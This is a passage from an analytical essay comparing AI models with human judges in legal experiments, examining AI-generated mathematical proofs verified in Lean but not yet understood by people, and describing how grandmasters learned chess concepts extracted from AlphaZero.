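Posner and Saran tried several ways to make GPT-4o more like the judges. When they told it that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too, it mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work but called it irrelevant. Its verdicts moved slightly closer to the judges' on average, but only because the precedent stopped having an effect. When they asked it to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 17 or 18 in every version.

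Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of these judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. But when they asked it to apply each judge's philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time, even though it could describe why somebody might depart from a rule. When applying the realist judge's philosophy, it used policy arguments to defend the precedent.

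Only one prompt produced a sympathy effect. When GPT-4o was asked to assess, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right, it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was *sympathetic*. The paper presents this as bringing the model closer to the judges, but the effect as described runs in the opposite direction from theirs.

Most of the newer models that Posner and Saran tested also decided more like the students than the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro differed from the judges by about 59 points on average and from the students by 33. Always following the precedent would produce differences of about 58 and 35 points, so Gemini 3 Pro must have followed it almost every time. But Llama 4 Scout and, at one setting, GPT-4.1 favored the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues because it read summaries of the longest documents.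 That seems unlikely, because the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

### Choosing the law for a car accident

A rule specifies in advance which facts decide a case, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves the judge to weigh the circumstances. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) compared the two by giving 61 federal judges an invented lawsuit. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) later gave the same materials to GPT-5.

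In the lawsuit, Beatrice Parker suffers severe injuries while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court values her pain and other noneconomic losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The friends live in one of these states and have the accident in the other. Rodgers then moves to Wyoming or South Dakota, where a judge must choose which state's law to apply.

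Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard that favors the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both friends lived at the time. They also varied which of the two friends was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. On their definition of the correct answer, the results were:

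| Where the judge sits | Correct law | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-5 was correct in all 200 runs, while the judges were correct in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%. Sympathy had no detectable effect on either. The judges chose Nebraska law 70% of the time when it was correct and 68% of the time when it wasn't, so the correct legal answer made almost no difference to their choices overall. Posner and Saran suspect that many judges wanted to avoid the damages cap because it would have denied a badly injured woman most of her compensation, but the sample is too small to establish this.

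They also doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one correct answer. The standard lists several relevant facts, including where the injury happened, and the materials included a Hawaii case that applied the law of the place of the accident. Of the 29 supposedly wrong decisions, 26 were in South Dakota. If the standard allows either answer, only 3 decisions clearly departed from the law, out of the 13 in Wyoming.

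Gemini 3 Pro also gave the correct answer every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 92% of the time and GPT-4o 90%. GPT-4.1 scored 50%, about the same as the judges, but did so by always choosing the state where the friends lived, even in Wyoming. GPT-4o and two Llama models tended to avoid the cap, as the judges did. The two most capable models tested, both from 2025, were therefore the most formalist, and some other models shared at least one of the judges' apparent preferences.

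### Models that follow the law or do justice

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested whether models can give weight to both law and justice. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice, while people balanced the two.

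In a hypothetical case, a tenant pays her rent a day late because she was in the hospital, and her lease allows eviction for any late payment. A model that behaved as Katz and Zamir describe would order her eviction under the first instruction and ignore the lease under the second. A person might consider how clear the lease is, how late the payment was and what the landlord lost.

These results make it less likely that models can't recognize an unjust outcome. Models seem to have more difficulty deciding how serious an injustice must be to outweigh a rule. Katz and Zamir found that telling models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less formalistic, but the models remained far more rigid than people.

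However, a group's average can fall between law and justice even if no individual balances the two. If half the judges always followed the lease and the other half never did, they would evict the tenant 50% of the time. Researchers could test whether individuals balance law and justice by giving each person a series of cases in which the hardship gradually increases.

The models also varied much less than people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* found the same when it compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges sentencing defendants in two fictional cases. Low variation helps defendants whose sentences would otherwise depend on which judge they got. But it also means a model's mistake will recur in every similar case, and agreement won't reveal it, as with the models that marked the Thai bar exam.

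### The case that the judges made mistakes

Somebody who values consistency can point out that the law tells judges to ignore some of what influenced them. Rachlinski (2015) notes in *Heart Versus Head* that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about the people before them. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed expected precedent to matter more than the defendant's character. Even a judge who thinks mercy has a place in criminal law could consider Horvat's remorse when sentencing him without changing what counts as aiding a war crime.

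This criticism uses standards that judges publicly accept, so it does not conflict with Winch's warning against measuring one practice by another's standards. The judges' written reasons also support it, because none of them defended the influence of sympathy. Three judges in the war-crimes experiment voted to reverse after writing reasons for upholding, and Spamann and Klöhn corrected those votes in the data.

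The car-accident case produced plainer mistakes. Of the 26 judges who chose the supposedly wrong law in South Dakota, 14 said that the friends lived in different states, because Rodgers had moved after the accident. The law counts where they lived at the time of the accident. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions that favored Nebraska law, and GPT-5 never made it.

This mistake led 9 of 23 judges to full damages under Nebraska law but only 5 of 25 to the Kansas cap. The difference could be chance, or some judges may have read the law less carefully when a mistake helped the injured woman.

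The consistency argument is strongest where the law has one measurable goal. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. A statistical model predicted this better than the judges, and the researchers estimated that using it could cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. Posner and Saran reply that few important disputes have a single goal like this. In a war-crimes appeal, for example, no later event will show whether the decision was correct.

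### Posner's case for the human judges

Posner thinks judges sometimes serve the law by departing from its rules, because this prevents unjust or absurd results and helps keep the public's confidence. He and Saran suggest that models trained on judicial opinions and textbooks learn an "official story" in which judges only apply rules. If judges leave their real reasons out of their opinions, a model trained on those opinions will have trouble learning when judges depart from a rule.

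This explanation is incomplete, because models also learn from critics of the official account of judging, and GPT-4o could predict how Fuller's realists would vote. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that the instructions matter as well. A model may decide cases the way judges say they do when asked to act as a judge, but disregard the law when asked for justice.

Posner and Saran also argue that if following precedent made GPT-4o a better judge than the professionals, law students would be better judges too, which they consider implausible. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" I don't find this persuasive, because students could be worse than judges at questioning witnesses or running a trial but better at ignoring a defendant's charm when they apply a precedent.

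Aversion to the damages cap is a better example for Posner than sympathy, because it concerns whether injured people are compensated for their losses, and a judge could defend it in public. Two of the three judges who departed from Wyoming's rule did so openly, by invoking an exception for public policy. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. The ruling doesn't show that the judges were entitled to avoid the cap earlier, but it suggests that courts recognize their objection.

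### Using a model as evidence of what the law means

Some judges have begun to consult models about the meaning of words. In a 2024 insurance case, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom suggested that a model might help determine whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". He reasoned that models are trained on huge amounts of everyday writing, so their answers may reflect how ordinary people use the word.

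Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object that this treats a value judgment as a fact about language. If a sign says "no vehicles in the park", a dictionary definition of "vehicle" might cover a stroller, but someone who considers the sign's purpose would probably let it in. Before asking a model, a judge has to decide whether to mention the purpose, the park's usual visitors or only the word "vehicle". This choice can determine the answer, and the model can't establish which option the law requires.

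Making every judge use the same model and prompt would produce more consistent answers, but Pruss and Allen think it would only move the subjective choices to the developers and whoever wrote the prompt. They also don't think a survey would solve the problem. Researchers have adjusted prompts until a model's answers resembled survey responses about what counts as a vehicle. A close match shows that the model can reproduce the survey, but not that the majority's view should decide whether a girl may ride her bicycle through the park.

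Their objection also applies to GPT-5's perfect score. Anyone who cited its 100 identical choices in South Dakota as proof that the state where the friends lived must decide the case would be treating the model's way of weighing the facts as evidence of how judges ought to weigh them. The objection is much weaker where the law already specifies the answer. A judge who asked a model *when* the friends' residence counts could check its answer against the cited authorities.

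### Evidence that would separate the readings

Researchers could show judges how sympathy affected decisions in the war-crimes case and ask whether it should have. If most said no and changed their votes, that would be good evidence of error. If they defended the influence and could say which kinds of remorse should count, sympathy would look more like a criterion. Judges' oaths might make them reluctant to admit to sympathy, so the researchers could ask them anonymously about another judge's decision, or have the same judge decide Horvat's case and later Vuković's.

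A criterion should also carry over to new cases. Judges who object to the cap should avoid it more often as the gap between the cap and the victim's losses grows, and should rarely avoid it when the gap is $5,000. They should still avoid it with more time and a note reminding them which date counts for residence. If most of them switched back to the supposedly correct law after reading the note, their earlier choices were probably mistakes.

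To test the models, researchers would need to tell them that judges may depart from a rule in cases of serious injustice, and give them examples of departures that judges accept and reject. The models would then decide new cases alongside judges who hadn't seen the models' answers. If the models and judges departed from the rules in the same cases, and changing the size of the injustice affected both groups' decisions in the same way, the models' earlier formalism was probably due to their instructions. Katz and Zamir's findings suggest that at least the models they tested would go too far and ignore rules that judges would follow.

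## Mathematical proofs that are checked but not yet understood

Mathematicians can test whether a proof is correct, whereas no test could show whether the federal judges or the GPT models had decided their cases correctly. A program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs that passed this check before any mathematician could explain them. Mathematicians now have to decide whether a correct proof can still lack something that a good reason should have.

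### What a proof checker verifies

Lean, a widely used checker, can also be viewed as a programming language, as Letovsky notes in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026). A short theorem shows how it works. If two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². Proving this in Lean takes four steps:

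1. Somebody states the theorem in Lean's language: for all integers a, b, c and d, there are integers e and f such that (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = e² + f².
2. A person or a model writes a proof. It could choose e = ac − bd and f = ad + bc, then multiply out both sides to show that they are equal.
3. Lean translates the proof into elementary steps.
4. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems, and that the result is exactly the stated theorem. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

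Human referees have more discretion. *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) points out that they decide subjectively whether a proof gives enough detail, and that mathematicians usually accept a proof with small errors if somebody can fix them.

People and machines can fully share the standard used by the proof checker Lean. If a mathematician and a language model disagree about a formal proof, they can both run the checker, which applies the same rules to every proof. Neither needs to know what the theorem is for. This works because engineers can specify the criterion in full, as they can for software that calls tennis balls in or out.

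### What people still have to check

Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its writer intended. If somebody typed "real numbers" instead of "integers" for e and f, the statement would be trivial, because any nonnegative number equals the square of its square root plus 0². Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof, but nobody would have proved the theorem about integers. In research mathematics, a statement may depend on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change its meaning. Still, reading the statement and its definitions is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

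Readers also need to run the check themselves. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems to test AI systems. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Bessis quotes in *The fall of the theorem economy*, found that some of the AI solutions were wrong even though they came with claims of a Lean formalization.

The checker can have faults too. In July 2026, Lean and a second checker both accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, but the disproof turned out to exploit bugs in the software. Such failures don't make the standard less shared, since everyone agreed the disproof was worthless once they knew about the bugs.

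People also choose the axioms. Some mathematicians reject the principle, used in many ordinary proofs, that either a statement or its negation must be true. They can still accept Lean's check that a theorem follows from that principle.

### What a correct proof can lack

The proof above is correct, but it gives no hint of where ac − bd came from. The philosopher and mathematician Jeremy Avigad compares it with a better one. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i² = −1. The norm of such a number is

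N(a + bi) = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b²

so every sum of two squares is a norm. Replacing i with −i throughout a multiplication leaves it valid, and it follows that the norm of a product is the product of the norms:

N(αβ) = N(α)N(β)

The theorem follows immediately. The equation (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i also shows where the 4 and 7 in the example came from.

Lean accepts both proofs, but mathematicians tend to prefer the second because it explains the result and uses ideas that are fundamental to number theory. They can also reuse it. For example, they might try numbers of the form a + b√−2 and find that the same theorem holds for a² + 2b², whereas if they knew only the first proof, they would have to guess a new formula.

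Avigad therefore treats understanding as a set of abilities. A person who understands a proof can justify each step and also see how to find the proof and others like it. Mathematicians sometimes verify an argument line by line and still feel they don't understand it. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that most mathematicians also want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another.

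In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the American mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians should measure their success by whether they help people think more clearly about mathematics, not by an "abstract production quota" of theorems. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a huge computer calculation to prove that four colors are enough for any map. Thurston thought their critics mostly accepted the theorem but still wanted to understand why it was true.

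Thurston had caused a similar problem without a computer. Early in his career he proved results about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other people started leaving the field. He later decided that he had given them theorems without teaching them how he thought. In his next area of research, he spent much more time explaining his thinking.

### Mathlib and the 200,000-line proof

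Mathlib is a library of Lean proofs that people curate so others can build on them. In early 2026, the startup Math Inc used AI to produce a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's proofs about the densest way to pack equal spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Viazovska had won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, for this work. According to Bessis, the Lean version was 200,000 lines long, and many people who work on formal mathematics were angry about it.

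The complaint about the new code was that later projects couldn't easily use it. There was no reason to doubt the theorems, which mathematicians already understood from Viazovska's own proofs. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls the missing step canonization, which means turning a one-off formal proof into mathematics that is general, reusable and compatible with the rest of a library. For example, a one-off proof might establish a fact about a single function, while a library would need it for every function of that kind. Canonization can change the definitions and sometimes the theorem.

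Credit was also an issue. Mathlib contributors had been working for years on formalizing Viazovska's results. Bessis reports that Math Inc drew on their earlier insights, went silent and then announced that it had finished, which left little reward for anyone who cleaned up the code. Patrick Massot, an expert in formal mathematics, feared that AI companies would turn the area into a wasteland and advised young people to choose less prominent projects. Much the same happened with foliations, except that Thurston could go back and explain his thinking.

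Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into an intelligible layer, like Mathlib, and a layer Bessis calls "Mathslop", which would contain correct results whose proofs nobody has ever understood. Mathslop could still be valuable.

One mathematics professor replying to the essay doubted its claim that mathematicians reward only theorems. In this professor's experience, colleagues care more about what someone brings to their intellectual community, though the professor added that this might be because they weren't trying to settle famous conjectures. Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on, so another reader went too far in arguing that an unreadable proof makes it impossible to assess which assumptions are essential. But the list doesn't show where the proof relies on an axiom or whether another argument could avoid it.

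### Two AI proofs from autumn 2026

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which dates from 2008, is about whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on random inputs. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains it with polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose value stays between 0 and 1. One example is

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

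The influence of a bit is the change in f when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.04 / 2 = 0.02.

According to the conjecture, some bit of the polynomial f always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. The variance of f is v, and its degree d is the largest number of bits multiplied together. A polynomial of this kind gives the probability that a quantum computer outputs yes. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer could estimate that probability for most inputs by reading influential bits one at a time until the polynomial's value hardly varies.

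On the third day of a run, a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which was verified in Lean. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August, then read the proof and told the company that it brings everything together "in a rather magical way". In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, posted on November 8, two days after the company's announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that human experts had understood the proof and that these four had already written an exposition, but admitted to not having understood it yet. The four readers were unusually well prepared, and the proof extends earlier work by people in their field.

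When OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6, the proof had been checked but not yet understood. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that for many problems no efficient method can guarantee even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. One such problem is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known efficient method always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum, and if the conjecture is true, no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage (assuming P ≠ NP). The proof-checking program Lean accepted a formal version of OpenAI's proof. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* on October 7 that apparently almost none of OpenAI's new proofs had been understood by any human.

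That post quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, who had worked toward proving the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Many of its citations were irrelevant, and it relied on earlier work without explaining how it got around known obstacles. When she asked Astra, an OpenAI model, what one component was supposed to achieve, the model had to combine claims from all over the paper. She could still tell that the proof introduces a completely new code, a way of writing out solutions so that random tests can detect errors. She called it "some alien craziness" and thought there might also be a proof using a more natural code.

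Moshkovitz's messages show an expert starting to understand a proof, and the exposition by Blanc and colleagues shows that experts can reach a full understanding. Many other proofs may take longer to understand. The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) describes many AI-powered proofs as too big for humans to digest. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes the first paper about another machine-made construction. In that paper, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol used machines to decipher the original paper and compared the results with its formal certificate, but explicitly didn't claim to have verified the construction.

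### New rules for publishing proofs

In July 2026, the Fields Medalist Terence Tao lectured on these problems. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, communicating it clearly, digesting and accepting it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. He expects AI to speed up the first two stages much more than the others, which would leave a growing number of undigested proofs.

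Better writing by AI may not solve the problem of proofs that are checked but not understood. Tao finds that AI systems often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the most interesting ones. But too much polish can remove the awkward remarks and unusually careful lemmas that show readers where a proof is difficult. As a young man, Tao struggled angrily through Jean Bourgain's papers and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

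Tao suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct attributions. By the essay's standard, a proof should also count as incomplete if no human can explain it properly, even if a checker has verified it. This is a reasonable rule for journals because referees have limited time. The word "incomplete" is harder to defend if it means that the argument has a gap, since a verified proof has none. It makes more sense as a description of a proof that has been through only two of Tao's five stages.

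It is also unclear what counts as a proper explanation. Mathematicians can explain why the four-color theorem reduces to a finite list of cases and how a computer checks them, but nobody can keep all the cases in mind. The proof would be incomplete under a strict reading of Tao's rule but acceptable under a looser one.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules with a similar aim for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors can submit at most five papers each. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and both authors and reviewers may use AI.

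An author could still read out an explanation that a model wrote. A live talk with questions would test understanding better, particularly if someone asked whether the proof still works under a weaker assumption. That would test the abilities Avigad describes.

Tao also wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining. The race over Unique Games shows why this matters. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish their own result, on a related conjecture, before OpenAI's proof appeared. They posted 95 pages three days after hearing a rumor about OpenAI's proof. On the first page, they warned that the mathematics was complete but the paper wasn't yet in the state they would have liked, according to the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 in *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

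### The view that truth is enough

Some people think a verified proof gives mathematicians most of what they need. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who argues that if mathematics is valuable for discovering truths that don't depend on our understanding, we should welcome AI systems that find and confirm useful ones.

A mathematical result can be informative even without an explanation of why it is true. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers grows roughly as n to the power ω, and computer scientists had wanted to know ω since the 1960s. Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that ω is exactly 9/4. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that it was 2, and they could correct that belief without understanding the proof. Many theorems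 in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic's proof of it the same month removed that assumption from all of them.

Tao replies that many applications become possible only after people have fully digested the theory behind them. AI systems also learned from theories that people had spent centuries reworking. These are good reasons not to stop at verification, but they don't show that somebody who wants only the answer is mistaken. The mathematician Levent Doğan raises a different doubt. He asks why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems yet remain unable to explain them. If AI learns to explain them too, mathematicians may not have to choose between truth and understanding for long. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* answers that it assumes no such limit on AI and asks only that a proof not be accepted until it has been explained.

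### Whether understanding is part of a good reason

Bessis feared that mathematicians would look like sore losers if they started defending understanding after an AI lab had proved the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematicians valued understanding long before machines could prove theorems. In the nineteenth century, Richard Dedekind published four versions of his proof of a single theorem, and mathematicians still look for new proofs of results that nobody doubts. *Epistemic Value of Proof* criticizes the view that correctness is the ultimate goal of a proof. If correctness were the ultimate goal, systems that guarantee it would be the ideal way to produce proofs, and much of this reworking would be pointless.

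Whether understanding is a criterion for judging a proof depends on what the proof is a reason for. To be a reason to believe a theorem, a formal proof only has to state the theorem correctly and pass a sound checker. Understanding used to matter even for this. Avigad argues that mathematicians trust long informal proofs because they understand them, since writing out every formal step by hand would take far too long and invite errors. Checkers can now provide much of that assurance.

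A proof is better at explaining why a theorem is true, and at suggesting what else might be true, if its ideas are general and its steps are well motivated. These features should matter to any reader who wants to prove more theorems. The second proof about sums of squares, for example, leads on to a² + 2b² whether the reader is a student or a model. Avigad's account allows for this because he defines understanding by abilities and leaves open whether a person, a community or a neural network has them.

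Other features matter because of the reader's limits. Mathematicians divide long proofs into short lemmas because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Avigad compares this to assembling a machine on a table that holds only a few parts at a time. A model that can keep track of more needs fewer divisions, so a proof might be well organized for a model but impossible for a person to follow. People and models could therefore agree that a general lemma is better than a narrow one but disagree about whether a 200,000-line proof is too long.

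*The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that funders may stop paying for human understanding of proofs once machines can produce and check them. Mathematicians can reply that understanding enables people to find the next result. That reply depends on people still finding results that models would miss, which looked much less certain after October 2026. If people stop finding such results, mathematicians will have to argue that human understanding is worth funding even when it produces no new theorems.

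## Grandmasters learning chess concepts from AlphaZero

People may be able to use a machine's discovery in new cases before anyone can fully explain it. AlphaZero, a program made by Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or commentary. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the program's internal activity and tested whether four of the world's best players could learn them from examples.

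AlphaZero and human players share many chess concepts, presumably because those concepts help anybody win. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers can accurately predict many human concepts from the network's internal activity. Schut and colleagues looked for what else AlphaZero had learned.

### Finding a concept inside the network

When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction, which is a second list that gives each number a weight. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

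AlphaZero also searches ahead through possible moves and replies. The researchers took the line of play that it rated best and a worse line from the same search. They then looked for a direction v that scored the better line at least as high at every step:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t), for every step t

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's numbers after t moves of the better and the worse line. Suppose the network has only three numbers, and the better line produces (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 2), while the worse line produces (2, 3, 4) and then (4, 4, 2). The direction (0, 1, 0) works because it gives the better line scores of 5 and 6 and the worse line scores of 3 and 4. For plans that are good because they prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

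One of the layers the researchers used has 16,384 numbers, so many directions will fit any one pair of lines, just as many rules fit the start of the pupil's number series. To narrow the choice, they preferred directions with few nonzero weights and added other lines of worse play that branched off at later moves.

### Keeping concepts that are teachable and new

Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. AlphaZero had probably learned the concepts from these positions late in its training.

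The researchers then checked whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student for each concept was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. Students learned a concept faster from its own examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

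To check for novelty, the researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the candidates. However, the test measures what is missing from human games as AlphaZero represents them, so a concept could pass even if grandmasters know it but rarely play it.

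For each surviving concept, the researchers searched for more positions where AlphaZero's best line scored higher than a worse line along the concept's direction at every step. Each position became a puzzle, with AlphaZero's choice as the solution.

### How the four grandmasters did

All four players held or had held world championship titles. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in total, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which concept a puzzle belonged to.

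| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | New puzzles solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% afterwards, so they still missed AlphaZero's choice more than half the time. Their scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls had been equally likely, there would have been about a 5% chance of at least eight rises among the ten changes. The puzzles varied in difficulty and the researchers assigned them to the two tests at random, so the later ones may have been easier by chance.

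The players called some of the ideas "clever" and "something new". One described a puzzle as "very complicated", and after seeing the solution, a player said the idea was very nice but hard to spot.

### A bishop that goes to g5 and comes back

In one puzzle, a grandmaster playing White put a bishop on e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the center. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. It is Black's turn again, and the position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black now has a pawn on h6.

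Three moves later, Black moves a knight to g4, and a Black bishop can now take White's queen. White takes the knight with a pawn, the bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop together worth 6, with no immediate win. But White is better, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

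Strong players already know that they can provoke a weakness or sacrifice a queen. The unfamiliar part is provoking this small weakness so that a queen sacrifice will work several moves later. A player who would never have found AlphaZero's reason can therefore still understand it.

The concept behind the puzzle is harder to state. In a second puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice near White's king. The grandmaster could explain what the queen move protected and prevented, but called the pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that the plans in both puzzles exploit the opponent's weaknesses to improve White's position, but they admit that it may not be clear exactly what the plans have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles on it beforehand and two of four afterwards.

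### Whether they learned a reason or a habit

A grandmaster who has seen a dozen surprising solutions might start to distrust natural moves and look for strange ones. This would raise the scores without teaching anyone a particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it affects top players less, since they routinely look for moves that aren't obvious.

The players also summarized their thinking at each stage, but the scores in the table measure only how often they found AlphaZero's solution. A player who had only become more suspicious of natural moves could therefore have scored higher without understanding why AlphaZero's less natural moves worked.

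The researchers describe no comparison group of players, although they used a comparison when teaching the student networks. They could add one for the players by having some grandmasters study AlphaZero's lines from random positions before the final test. If those grandmasters improved as much as the others, the selected concepts would not explain the improvement.

A second test could use positions that look right for a concept but aren't. Suppose someone altered the bishop puzzle so that a pawn on h6 no longer endangered Black's king. A player who had understood the reason would move the bishop straight to e3, while one who had only learned to make the surprising move would still put it on g5. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests another method, in which a model teaches a chess concept through examples and quizzes, and the learner then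 predicts whether the concept applies to new boards.

Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and say that drawing statistical conclusions would take a larger study. Still, the scores and comments make it plausible that the players learned something they could use on new positions.

### Larger studies of learning from machines

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) included the comparison group that the chess study lacked. Its 1,155 participants earned points by making ten moves through a network of links. An obvious strategy, taking 200 points on every move, earns up to 2,000. Accepting three losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 earns up to 2,650. A simple learning program discovered the second strategy in about five minutes by practicing on 1,000 networks.

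The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the first eight players were machines. Later players chose someone from the previous generation to copy, then solved new networks on their own. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 mixed groups, people learned it from the machines, and in nine of those groups people still used it in the last generation. About 30% to 50% of the people in each later generation of the mixed groups wrote that they accepted losses on purpose, so many of them could state the strategy as well as use it.

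The experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues is much stronger evidence than the grandmaster study that people can learn from a machine's example, but its participants were learning something simpler. Their strategy, "accept losses early to reach bigger gains", fits into one sentence, unlike AlphaZero's concepts. In pilot experiments, people couldn't learn or pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves.

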